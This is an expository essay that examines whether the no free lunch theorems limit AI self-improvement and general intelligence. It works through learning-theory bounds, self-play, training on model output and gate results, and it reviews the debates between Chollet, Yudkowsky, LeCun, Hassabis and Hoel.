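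Practice on earlier problems doesn't help either. Suppose a program searches 1,000 functions of 100 points each, one after another, and carries its rewritten code from each search to the next. We can treat these functions as a single function on 100,000 points. If all such functions are equally likely, the theorem applies to the whole series, so the thousandth search does no better on average than the first.

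A program can raise its uniform average by rewriting itself to avoid repeated queries or to make better use of the values it finds. English's *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* divides black-box search into generating a sample of values and using that sample to produce a result. No free lunch analyses assume that all algorithms use their samples in the same way, so a program that returns the last point it queried can gain by returning the best point instead. Once a program never repeats a query and returns its best point, no change to how it chooses queries can raise its uniform average.

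All of this also applies to evolution and science. We can describe evolution as a search in which each new organism is a query and its reproductive success is the value. Wolpert and Macready say in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that the theorem holds for biological coevolution, in which species adapt to one another, as long as no situation recurs exactly. Scientists also search, choosing experiments based on earlier results. Both processes have improved their own methods. Sexual reproduction changed how evolution combines variations, and statistics changed how scientists design experiments. Under the uniform average, neither change would have helped. If the theorem showed that AI systems can't improve themselves, it would also show that evolution and science can't.

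### Choosing methods by their test results

A simple way for a system to improve is to generate several methods and keep the one that scores best on a test. Cross-validation is a standard version of this. A user divides the labelled examples into parts, trains each method on all parts but one, and tests it on the part left out. The user repeats this until every part has served as the test, then keeps the method with the fewest errors.

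Wolpert compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation, which picks the method with the most errors. He concludes that the two perform equally well unless the distribution of problems is suitably related to the set of candidate methods. In the earlier three-digit problem, cross-validation would choose the rule that copies the first digit, which gets all five labelled inputs right, and anti-cross-validation would choose "always 0", which gets four right. But the two rules do equally well on the unseen inputs under the uniform average.

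A test score can still be a reliable guide to performance on new examples from the same source. Goldblum and colleagues imagine someone choosing among 100 million models by their error on 20,000 validation examples, which played no part in training. With so many candidates, the winner might seem likely to owe its score to luck. The compression bound can settle this if we give every model an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, instead of larger shares to shorter programs. With N models and n validation examples, the most by which any model's true error is then likely to exceed its validation error is

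ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With N = 10⁸, n = 20,000 and δ = 0.01, this is √(23.03/40,000), or 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues say that the gap is "less than 3.4%" with a probability above 99%, which is true but looser than their own formula gives. They probably dropped the 2 from the denominator, because the formula gives 3.4 only with n in place of 2n.

The number of candidates matters little because the formula contains only its logarithm. With 10¹⁶ models, the gap grows to just 3.2 points. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that tens of thousands of examples would be enough to select from all models that fit into a very short program, citing a good image classifier written in 280 characters. That is too few examples for a similarly small gap. At seven bits per character, there are 2^1,960 texts of that length, and the formula then gives a gap of 18 points for 20,000 examples.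 Reducing it to 2.4 points would take about 1.2 million examples.

This guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's tie for the same reason as the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation. If the labels were coin tosses, the best of 100 million unrelated models would get about 52% right on the validation set and the worst about 48%, but both would get 50% on new examples. Each model's gap between validation accuracy and accuracy on new examples would be within the bound, but choosing the model with the higher validation score would not improve accuracy on new examples.

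A self-improving system can also violate the guarantee's condition that candidates must not depend on the validation examples. It uses the scores of earlier versions to propose later ones, so information about the examples leaks into the proposals. If it learns only whether each version passed or failed, there are fewer than 2^1,000 different versions it could propose over 1,000 rounds. The formula still applies to that many candidates, but with 20,000 examples it allows a gap of 13 points. Exact scores leak more than passes and failures do. Using fresh validation examples in every round solves the problem, but someone has to supply them.

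### Learning which expert to follow

Another guarantee from learning theory doesn't require new examples to resemble old ones. It concerns a learner that can follow any of N experts, which can be any methods of prediction. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an expert and then sees every expert's loss, a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The learner's regret is its total loss over all the rounds minus the lowest total loss of any single expert.

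The learner begins with a weight of 1 on each expert. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and it picks experts at random in proportion to their weights. With a suitable η, its expected regret is at most

√((T/2) ln N)

This holds for any sequence of losses, even if an adversary chooses them, so long as the adversary can't foresee the learner's random picks.

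To prove it, we follow the total weight, which starts at N. If the learner's expected loss in a round is ℓ, a standard inequality shows that the new total is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times the old one. After T rounds, the total is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's total expected loss. But it can't be less than the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

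L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

and the right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound.

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 152 more than the best expert's, or 1.5 more per hundred rounds. Over a million rounds, this bound falls to 0.15 per hundred. If the outcomes are coin tosses, however, every expert makes 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds on average, and so does the learner. If the experts guess independently, the luckiest of them makes about 4,875, so the regret is about 125. This is within the bound, but the learner does no better than guessing, as the no free lunch theorems require.

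The regret guarantee is less helpful to a company developing AI systems than to someone comparing weather forecasts. A forecast can be scored whether or not anyone followed it, but a company that trains one design learns little about the designs it rejected. Its choice also affects which designs it can try next, whereas regret compares the learner with experts facing the same sequence of losses. The learner can only approach the best expert available, so doing better requires new experts.

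### The search for a search

Finding a good new method might be as hard as solving the original problem. Dembski (2006) made this argument in *The Conservation of Information* on behalf of the Discovery Institute, which promotes the view that an intelligent designer created living things. Dembski and Marks (2010) developed it further in *The Search for a Search*. They start from the claim that any search works as well as blind search on average, so a successful search needs assistance, and then ask where the assistance comes from.

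A simplified version uses the bicycle lock with 10,000 possible codes. A single blind guess succeeds with probability 1/10,000. If we weight all methods of choosing a code equally, their average probability of success is also 1/10,000. Someone who picks a method blindly therefore has at most a 2/10,000 chance of getting one that succeeds at least half the time, because a higher chance would push the average above 1/10,000. If exactly two in 10,000 methods succeed half the time and the rest never do, picking a method blindly and then using it succeeds with probability 1/10,000, the same as guessing the code directly.

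Dembski and Marks also claimed that when nothing is known about a search, any departure from uniform guessing makes it worse than random on average. The blog post *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) questions this, since the no free lunch theorems suggest the two should tie. The difference comes from their measure, active information, which is the logarithm of a method's success probability divided by that of blind search. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and someone picks the left box with probability 0.9. They succeed half the time, as a blind guesser would. But their active information is +0.85 bits if the prize is on the left and −2.32 bits if it is on the right, which averages −0.74. The average is negative because the logarithm falls more when the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.1 than it rises when the probability goes from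 0.5 to 0.9.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Dembski in 2007 that a uniform distribution is an assumption about the world, and that ignorance doesn't justify it. If every assignment of fitness to genomes were equally likely, changing one letter of an organism's DNA would be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with random letters, but real mutations are usually far less harmful than that.

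The same reply applies to the search for a search. Engineers improve training methods step by step rather than drawing them blindly from all possible methods, and this works because a small change to a good method usually leaves it fairly good. They can also reuse what they find. Suppose a manufacturer gives all its locks the same code. Opening the first lock takes 5,000.5 attempts on average, but the next 999 take one each, which is about six attempts per lock. If every lock had its own random code, opening the first wouldn't help with the others. Dembski and Marks are right that a successful search has to get its advantage from somewhere, but it can come from a regularity in the problems, which a searcher can discover by trial and error.

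### Self-play

Some algorithms can outperform others on average in self-play, even when all problems have equal weight. In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game to train a champion, which then meets an outside opponent. Wolpert and Macready judge each of the champion's moves by its worst payoff, because a strong opponent will choose the most damaging reply.

In their smallest example, the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and each of the four payoffs is 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible games. Suppose the program tries one reply to each move and gets 1/2 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. The worst payoff of move 1 is then certain to be 1/2, while that of move 2 is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, so it averages 3/4. A program that chooses move 2 as its champion's move therefore does better on average than one that chooses move 1, even though all 16 games have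 the same weight.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which covers only scores that depend solely on the values obtained. The champion's score also depends on which move the program selects and on replies it never tried. In ordinary search, the values at points already queried carry no information about the values elsewhere, but here a payoff the program has seen for a move helps determine that move's final score.

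It also matters which games the program practises. Over the 16 games, a champion with no training scores 0.625 on average. If the program tries one reply to each move and then picks the more promising move, the average is 0.688. If it tries both replies to move 1 instead, the average is 0.719. Wolpert and Macready also find that testing one move thoroughly has an advantage in games with more moves and replies.

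"Coevolutionary Free Lunches" claims that some self-play algorithms are superior on every problem, but its proof shows only that they do better on average. Suppose a program must choose the move with the higher worst-case payoff, where each move has two possible replies and payoffs can be 1, 2 or 3. The program has tried one reply to each move and got 2 for move 1 and 3 for move 2. Move 2 has the better expected worst payoff. But if the untried reply to move 2 gives 1 and the untried reply to move 1 gives 3, move 1 would have been the better choice.

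The advantage is also limited, because two well-chosen practice games already give the best possible average, 0.719. Someone who knew all four payoffs in each of the 16 games would average the same.

### Ceilings, computing costs and new tasks

Every structured distribution similarly limits average performance. The inner-product formula gives each algorithm's average performance on that distribution, and no system can exceed the highest of these averages. On the eight single-peaked arrangements of four points, the climber already finds the 3 every time, so self-improvement cannot raise its success rate.

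Noise can keep the ceiling well below perfection. If hot, bright, smelly bowls are good seven times out of ten and nothing else distinguishes them, no learner can predict them with an error below 30%. Suppose a system starts at 50% and each generation halves the avoidable part of the error. The error falls to 40%, then 35%, then 32.5%, with each generation improving by less than the one before. We can't infer how high a ceiling is from the fact that it exists. For a task such as designing computer chips, it could be far above what human engineers achieve.

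Limits on computing time can stop a system long before it reaches the ceiling. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the example of a list of 1,024 positions that contains a single 1 among 0s. Reading the whole list reveals the position of the 1, which is 10 bits of information. A program with time to read only half the list gains 5.5 bits on average, because it is equally likely to find the 1, gaining 10 bits, or to narrow its position to the other 512 places, gaining 1 bit. A faster program can extract more from the same list, up to 10 bits.

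A system may also improve on one set of tasks and then face another. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, their probabilities, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. He requires, among other things, that the system succeed on a large enough share of tasks, say 95%. He proves that a system that fails on any possible task will miss this requirement if that task becomes common enough. His proof needs a change in the probabilities larger than the permitted failure rate, here 5%, although he says an "arbitrarily small" change is enough. A system that succeeds on 99% of its tasks would still succeed on 98% if a task it always fails came to make up 1% of the total. It would miss the requirement only if that task's share rose above about 4%.

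### Training a model on its own output

A language model can produce unlimited text, which could serve as training data for its successor. Zenil and colleagues show why imitation alone brings no improvement. If the old model gives its possible outputs the probabilities Q and the new one gives them the probabilities R, the new model's expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the uncertainty in the old model's output, which the new model can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when they are equal, so a perfectly trained new model is a copy of the old one.

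In practice the copy can be worse, because training uses a limited sample. Suppose each generation sets each output's probability to its frequency among N samples from the previous one. The probability that two random outputs differ, a simple measure of diversity, is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 1,000 samples, it halves on average in about 693 generations.

Data from outside can correct the model, even if their share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes its old probabilities with the correct ones in each generation. If the correct probabilities have shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive generations, only a hundredth of the original error is left after 99 generations, and the error keeps falling towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error remains forever.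 The error disappears in the long run only if the shares add up to infinity, assuming that no single generation uses outside data alone.

These results assume that training reproduces its target, that the correct probabilities stay the same and that nobody selects among the model's outputs. Selection can make improvement possible. Zenil and colleagues accept that chess programs can improve by playing themselves, since the rules determine who wins regardless of what the program predicts. Proof checkers can similarly test mathematical proofs, and measured running times can test how fast code is. In their subtitle they claim that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but they define this so broadly that it includes any neural network that builds and tests explicit hypotheses. Their mathematics supports the more modest conclusion that a system can't improve by imitating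 itself and needs some independent test of its outputs.

Experience with language models also supports this. Chen and colleagues rank the available tests from formal proof checkers down to a model's own assessment of its work, and find that systems improve themselves most where the tests are most reliable. In one study they describe, nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. Chen and colleagues warn that the most advanced work takes place inside companies, and that outsiders can see only what those companies publish.

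### Checking that a change is an improvement

Even an independent test can't recognise every improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate, a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version of a system. In the paper's simplest case, a version's true score is 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input and 0 otherwise, and the current version scores 0.

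A new version can run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. A standard theorem of computer science guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts this version, it has accepted one that is no better, and if it rejects this version, it has rejected a real improvement. Every gate therefore makes a mistake on some proposal.

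Moser and colleagues prove similar results for a program that only has to find one improvement among the proposals. They also prove them for gates that make random choices and may err up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome proposal harder to construct, but it still exists.

Like the textbook no free lunch theorem, this is a worst-case result and doesn't average over problems. It also allows proposals to run for any length of time and requires the gate to make no mistake in either direction. A gate can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything. A more useful example is the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. The system can still improve through the changes its gate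 accepts.

A time limit removes the paradox. Moser and colleagues prove that if a gate scores each version within a fixed number of steps and checks a finite list of proposals, it can always find one that improves the timed score when the list contains one. A version that ran this gate on itself would exceed the time limit and score 0.

But the timed score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a system solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them, so its timed score is 0. The first update makes it solve one task quickly and fail another. The timed score rises to 1, so the gate accepts the update. After five such updates, the timed score is 5, but the system solves only five of the ten tasks. This can happen without any attempt to deceive the gate, because the timed score leaves out correct answers that arrive after the limit. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional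 tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

Majumdar argues that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own general intelligence. He bases this on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. But his definition of general intelligence covers only systems with limited resources. A checker with more resources could run such a system to completion on any given task, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly. A system can also improve without certifying its general intelligence, by comparing two versions of itself on a random sample of the tasks that matter. The validation formula then gives a bound on the error in that comparison.

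### Measured gains

Learned optimisers are an early example of automated improvement in training methods. They replace the fixed formula for adjusting a network's weights with a small neural network that has learned from many earlier training runs. In 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google trained one called VeLO, using about 4,000 months of computing time on Google's AI chips. On about half of their own set of 83 tasks, it was more than four times as fast as a tuned version of Adam, a standard method. It did less well when networks were much larger, or training runs much longer, than those it had learned from. In 2023, Fady Rezk and colleagues tested it on a separate industry benchmark and found that it was no faster than its competitors and still needed tuning for each problem.

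AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. Chen and colleagues list it among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development. It made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This shortened training overall by about 1%, so the calculation probably took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped slightly to train the successors of the models it uses.

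Anthropic reported a similar contrast in 2026, based on measurements of its own systems. On a test of how much its models can speed up a piece of training code, the speedup rose from about 3 times to 52 times over successive models. Yet the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible. If such coding takes up half of a research project and becomes 52 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.96 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed, unless the other half, which includes deciding what to work on, also became faster.

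## The theorems in arguments about general intelligence and an intelligence explosion

A slow step in AI research, such as deciding what to work on, can delay self-improvement without making it impossible. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made a stronger claim in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, using the no free lunch theorem to support it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

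### Chollet's argument

The part of the essay that relies on the theorem has four steps:

1. No problem-solving algorithm can do better than chance across all possible problems.
2. General intelligence therefore doesn't exist, and intelligence has a meaning only in relation to a specific problem.
3. All the intelligent systems we know are highly specialised. One AI program plays Go, another sorts images into 10,000 categories, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
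4. So nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent just by tuning its brain. Its senses, body and environment have to develop with it.

An AI system that rewrites its own code tunes only its "brain". Chollet concludes that this can't lead to an explosion.

He is right that no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, if every problem has equal weight and the algorithms are black-box searches. So nobody can rank two algorithms without specifying which problems count. But the better algorithm may still be at least as good as the other on every problem that actually occurs. In the example of four points in a line, the climber loses to the descender only on arrangements with more than one peak, which its user may never encounter. The relevant problems can also be extremely varied, and could include everything people have ever tried to work out.

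When performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems, random search only ties with every other algorithm that never repeats a query, so the theorem gives it no special status. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of Chollet's essay, one reader overstates the theorem by concluding that random search is the only generally intelligent algorithm.

The theorem has no bearing on whether all known minds are specialised, which depends on facts about those minds and on what "specialised" means. Another LessWrong reader objects that in Chollet's sense, even AIXI would be specialised in the problem of being AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using Solomonoff induction, and it is about as general as an agent can be. If every possible system is specialised, we can't infer how far a system could improve from the fact that it is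 specialised.

Yudkowsky answers that humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't, because humans can solve a much more general range of problems. Human ability still isn't absolutely general. It works on the Moon because the Moon has a lot in common with the Earth. Electrons there have the same charge each time someone measures them, for example, so people can still rely on past experience. In a universe without such regularities, humans would be helpless.

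### Yudkowsky's ladder of predictors

Yudkowsky calls our universe "low-entropy", meaning that its future relates to its past in a way that can be described compactly. He argues that in such a universe we can rank predictors by how many kinds of pattern they can learn, and illustrates this with a series of coin flips.

A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is at the bottom. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.

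Laplace's rule of succession is more general. It assumes that the coin has some fixed but unknown probability θ of landing heads, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is then

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

For example, suppose the first four flips are heads. A coin with bias θ produces four heads with probability θ⁴, which averages 1/5 over all values of θ. It produces five heads with probability θ⁵, which averages 1/6. The probability that the fifth flip is also heads is therefore 1/6 divided by 1/5, or 5/6, which matches the formula.

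Equal weights on every bias lead to very different predictions from equal weights on every sequence, though both may sound neutral. With equal weights on sequences, ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024, and the next flip is still equally likely to be heads or tails. With equal weights on biases, ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/11, and an eleventh head then has a probability of 11/12. Some other sequences become less likely, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. For example, the probability of any particular sequence of five heads and five tails falls from 1/1,024 to 1/2,772.

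This assumption helps predictors but not searchers. Each flip gives information about θ, but reordering a sequence of flips doesn't change its probability, so all algorithms searching for a head would do equally well on average.

We can measure how much the rule's flexibility adds to its loss. The table gives each predictor's total loss over 1,000 flips. As in the bound for Solomonoff induction, the loss is log₂(1/q) bits when the predictor gave the outcome probability q.

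| Predictor | 500 heads | 730 heads | 70 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 0.73 | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,005 | 846 | 372 |

On the sequence with 730 heads, Laplace's rule does only five bits worse than the predictor designed for that sequence. On the sequence with 500 heads, it does five bits worse than always guessing 0.5. But when only 70 flips are heads, Laplace's rule beats both fixed guesses by more than 600 bits.

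Humans rank above Laplace's rule because they can spot patterns in the order of the flips. If heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads, while a person soon predicts every flip with near certainty. Solomonoff induction ranks highest, because it can learn any sequence that a program much shorter than the data can generate. Yudkowsky accepts that these predictors would do slightly worse than a fixed 50–50 guess in a universe that avoided patterns. He considers the loss small, and irrelevant because we don't live in such a universe.

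This convincingly answers the claim that general ability has no meaning. A more general predictor does well in a wider range of the environments the real world is likely to produce, even though it does slightly worse in some of them. The argument still relies on experience to identify those environments, so it doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction.

The argument also needs more than the fact that real problems aren't uniformly distributed, because a non-uniform distribution can favour either of two learners, as Wolpert (2021) stresses again in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by naming short descriptions as the kind of structure that favours the higher predictors.

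The ladder has two limitations as an argument about AI. It ranks predictors, but designing a better AI system is partly a search problem, and Everitt and colleagues found that simplicity helps much less with search. Also, Solomonoff induction, at the top of the ladder, needs unlimited computing power, so no real machine can run it. There is room to improve on human ability in principle, but the ladder doesn't show how much of that room a real machine could use.

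The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised Chollet's use of the theorem more bluntly in *Quickies*, a blog post from December 2017. He described the theorem as the "trivial" statement that no algorithm outperforms brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, and wrote that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". His description leaves out Wolpert's point about other distributions, but that point doesn't support Chollet's argument, because it gives no reason to expect that every algorithm will be unsuited to the world.

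### AI systems since 2017

Chollet's description of AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" was reasonable in 2017, when the leading systems typically did one thing. A program that played Go couldn't also label photographs or translate a letter. The description is no longer a good one, because a single language model can now translate, write programs, answer questions about a photograph and solve mathematical problems.

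People disagree about whether today's AI counts as general intelligence. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme at Google DeepMind, is more cautious in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026). He says the models' reasoning keeps getting more general, and that seven years ago he would have called today's models artificial general intelligence (AGI). But he thinks they still can't learn from experience.

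Language models are specialised too, in the kinds of text and images that people produce, and someone could cite this in Chollet's defence. The theorems would lead us to expect such specialisation, since every successful learner has to match some distribution. But this distribution turned out to be broad enough to cover much of what people do at a desk. Nobody could have used the theorems in 2017 to predict how broad a single system would become.

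### Chollet's other grounds

Most of the arguments in Chollet's essay don't depend on the theorem. He argues that intelligence comes largely from a person's surroundings, that exceptional individuals don't achieve exceptional power, that only a whole civilisation can build AI, and that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks.

To argue that intelligence depends on its surroundings, François Chollet points to children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language. Yudkowsky replies that evolution can rely on anything that a species' environment always supplies. Human vision doesn't develop properly without light in childhood, yet the visual part of the brain is far from a blank slate. Human children almost always grow up among other people, so evolution never had to produce a brain that could manage without them, and we can't infer from its absence that an engineer couldn't build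 one.

Chollet also compares improving a brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't help if the rest of the factory stays the same. Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience of a new situation. But proving that it needs some experience doesn't show how much it needs, and learning to control an unfamiliar body might take an AI system three days or three decades.

Chollet's argument from exceptional individuals is weaker. He claims that if brains were the main limit on problem-solving, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable. Aaronson raises von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as apparent counterexamples. Yudkowsky argues that humans differ too little to reveal what a very different mind could do. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic components and each were present in half the population, only about one person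 in 1,000 would have all ten. Evolution could therefore hardly select for the ability as a whole, so even a genius has much the same mental machinery as everyone else.

His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned Go by playing itself for three days, without any human games, and became far stronger than any human, which showed that the best human performance was not the limit. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a future system couldn't surpass human reasoning and science in the same way. The analogy is weaker here, because the winner of a Go game can be determined from the rules within minutes and at almost no cost, while testing a scientific idea may take years of experiments. Yudkowsky allows that someone might find a counterargument, and notes that no theorem settles the question.

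He cites a 1999 chess game to show that a crowd isn't always stronger than an individual. In that game, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four strong players. The result is evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently, but it is weak evidence about research, where one group can build on another's finished results without agreeing on every step.

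Chollet's best argument is about bottlenecks. He observes that the number of researchers and their resources have grown enormously, while progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been roughly linear. As a field grows, newcomers need longer training and specialists understand less of one another's work. One LessWrong reader who rejects the rest of the essay considers this its only valid argument and traces it to earlier work by the economist Robin Hanson.

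Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies and expects a unified AI system to avoid the problem, but he offers little evidence for either claim in his reply. He has a stronger case against Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period, since the world economy has done roughly that for a long time. However, an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so exponential growth needn't be an explosion.

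### General and universal intelligence

The theorem came up again in December 2025, in a public argument between two prominent AI figures that is described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He said, for example, that humans play chess badly compared with machines because they can't remember and explore enough possible moves.

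Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning, which he took to be the practical lesson of the no free lunch theorem. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and the large models behind current AI as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

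Universal intelligence has a definition of its own. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007 as

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

where the sum covers all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, and V(μ) is how well the agent can be expected to do in it. The weights are essentially those of the universal prior, not equal weights, so the theorem doesn't make all agents tie even on this measure. Anyone who wants to show that universal intelligence is impossible in practice needs a different argument, such as one about computing time.

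Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines isn't conclusive either, because being able to run any program doesn't mean being able to find the right one from data. A learner that only stores its examples can learn any noise-free labelling of a finite list once it has seen every input, but nobody would call it intelligent. If the task is instead to predict a sequence digit by digit, Putnam's result shows that his claim is false for any single learner that a computer can run.

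LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about the meaning of "general" than about the facts. LeCun compares human ability with all possible tasks. Hassabis compares it with what brains evolved to do, and finds it amazing that minds shaped by hunting and gathering could invent chess and build airliners. Neither comparison implies a limit on what machines can do. If anything, LeCun's chess example shows that machines can go far beyond humans at something people have practised for centuries.

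### The case for specialists

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They recommend that researchers give up AGI as a goal. They propose a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure its progress by how quickly it acquires new skills.

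They use the theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, arguing that no single algorithm works best for every problem. They then make what they see as the same point in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better.

The argument about energy is separate from the theorem, which contains no energy budget and would still hold for a computer with unlimited energy. The argument also depends on tasks having little in common. Suppose that 100 tasks all require the same basic skill, which takes 500 units of energy to learn, and that each task then takes another five units. One system can learn all 100 tasks with 1,000 units, while 100 separate specialists need 50,500 in total. A specialist with 1,000 units could use the remaining 495 to get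 better at its one task. So specialising can raise the best performance on a single task, while sharing the basic skill greatly reduces the energy needed to be competent at many.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a network worse at another because the two tasks pull its weights in different directions. This happens, but they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger. They also point out that planning is intractable in the worst case, so a system that restricts the situations it has to handle can avoid some very hard problems. This result concerns computing time, which is not a factor in the no free lunch theorems.

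The theorems do imply that better performance requires assumptions about the problems, but a broad assumption can still be useful. Laplace's rule assumes only that a coin's bias stays the same, and it comes within five bits of a specialist over 1,000 flips.

Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that greatly improved predictions of protein structure in 2021. AlphaFold shows how well a system designed for one task can do, but not that a general system with the same resources would do worse, and it predates the current generation of general models. In LeCun's 2026 interview with James Manyika of Google, the two agreed that the models that work well on proteins are still specialised rather than generic.

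In mathematics, a general model has overtaken specialised ones. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind had built for mathematics, together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, scored 35 on that year's problems. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and Google DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training in mathematics. Even with that training, Gemini differed from a system built only for mathematics.

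Goldfeder and colleagues sum up their position by saying that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. But they make an exception for systems that are specialised internally, such as those that send each query to a different part of the network, as many large models already do. Given that exception, their paper is mostly about how to build a broad system, and gives little reason to think that one is impossible.

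They also reply to Hassabis that human brains, even if they are approximately Turing machines, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. This is true, but almost all possible functions are tables of values with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. A system could solve every problem people care about and still handle an equally tiny fraction of possible functions.

Even if specialists always outperformed generalists, this wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that is good at AI research, which is a speciality. The system wouldn't need to be good at unrelated tasks such as folding laundry.

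### Trade-offs in evolution

In *Superintelligence is a free lunch* (2017), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel concedes that the theorem counts all possible problems without regard to how likely they are. He tries to keep the theorem's general idea without relying on its mathematics, proposing a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that adapting a brain, a network or an organism to one task handicaps it at others.

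Hoel's main argument is an analogy with evolution. No organism could be fitter than every other species in every environment, even though we can describe one. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, be tougher than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks a superintelligence could not exist either. He also describes a study by Julian Togelius and others that tested simple AI programs on computer games and found that none did well across all the games.

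Hoel's principle requires an algorithm's gains on some problems to come with losses on others that actually occur. The theorem allows those losses to fall on problems that never occur, so whether an algorithm must do worse on real problems is an empirical question. Some trade-offs of this kind certainly exist, but they stop a system from improving at everything only once it has reached the limit of what its resources allow. A reader of the essay commented that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and may themselves be a long way from the limit.

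*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written in reply to Hoel and the writer Kevin Kelly, argues that biology limits human intelligence in ways that don't apply to computers. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, run on little energy and cope with cells that misfire if they become too small. The post also argues that people who are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if mental abilities mainly traded off against one another. The biological limits are real, but the post is more speculative when it predicts how flexibly an AI system could switch between ways of thinking.

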